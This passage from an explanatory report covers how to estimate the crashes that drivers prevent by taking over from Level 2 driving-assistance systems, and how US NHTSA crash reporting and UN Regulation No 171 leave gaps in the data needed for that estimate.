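crashes prevented per mile = sum of p over all takeovers / assisted miles

Actual crashes with the automation on have to go in a separate count, because this formula covers only the ones that drivers prevented. The estimate also requires several kinds of data that no single source described so far provides for factory systems:

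- **Exposure.** The record should give assisted hours and miles by road type, light, weather and software version.
- **One clock.** Pedals, steering, the cancel button and the separate states of steering and speed control should share the same timestamps, at something like 100 samples a second. Recording the button would resolve many of the cases that ADAS-TO labels "System".
- **Checked reasons.** At least two people should label the reason for each takeover without seeing each other's answers, and publish how often they disagree.
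- **Failures without a takeover.** Reviewers should also examine randomly chosen stretches in which the automation stayed on.

The last item need not require much review. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 hours of assisted driving, and reviewers watch 1,000 randomly chosen minutes and find serious drift in five of them. That suggests about 3,000 such minutes across the fleet, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,000 to 7,000. This estimate is rough, but a log of takeovers could not provide one. Reviewers would still need a way to measure the car's position that does not rely on the camera.

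### What carmakers have to report

American regulators collect reports of crashes but not of takeovers. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires named companies to report a crash involving a Level 2 system within five days of learning about it. This applies to crashes in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed a tow.

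The system counts as engaged if it was on, or if someone tried to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began. At 108 km/h, a car travels 900 m in 30 seconds. Like the 15-second window in NHTSA's Tesla investigation, this window covers crashes just after a switch-off. But it also includes crashes for which the automation had little responsibility, such as one that happens 25 seconds after the driver took over on a clear road.

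NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to give their fleet size or mileage, so the crash counts are not rates. Some makers receive data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others may hear of it only if the owner contacts them. Suppose one maker has 50 crashes in a billion assisted miles and reports them all, while another has 20 in 100 million assisted miles but learns of and reports only 10. The first files five times as many reports but has a quarter of the crash rate.

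In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it is and plans a regulation to make the reporting permanent. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects a proposal to exempt Level 2 systems, because reports about them have informed many investigations. The agency also declined to require reports of near-misses, citing the extra work for companies.

UN Regulation No 171 comes closer to a usable record because it covers distance driven as well as crashes. Under the original 2024 text on EUR-Lex, a carmaker must tell the approval authority about any safety-critical event it learns of if the system was on in the five seconds before the event, and must then investigate whether the system contributed. The American order covers a crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over, but this duty may not.

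The maker must also send the authority a report at least once a year:

| Information | UN yearly report | US crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes known to the maker | Yes, as safety-critical events | Yes, if serious enough |
| Distance driven with the system active | Yes | No |
| Times the system switched itself off, by cause | Yes | No |
| Times the driver took over | No | No |
| Failures with no switch-off and no crash | No | No |

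The causes in the third row are system faults, exceeding the system's limits, and "other". A worn lane line and a tight bend could therefore both count as exceeding a limit, and the required information does not include road type or weather. An authority could calculate how often a system disengages itself per kilometre, but not how often drivers intervene to correct it. The reporting rules do not require anyone to publish the figures.

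Crash recorders supply only some of the missing data. The UN regulation on them, also on EUR-Lex, excludes the location, date and time of the event from the data it covers. This protects drivers' privacy, but an investigator with no other source for these details could not check the lane markings or the weather at the site.

These duties may change. The United Nations (2025) has circulated amendments to Regulation No 171. In December 2025, a working group was still discussing a proposal for data storage in Level 2 systems, according to documents listed under UNECE. Another proposal before the group would require manufacturers to report manoeuvres that the system starts while the driver is not paying attention.
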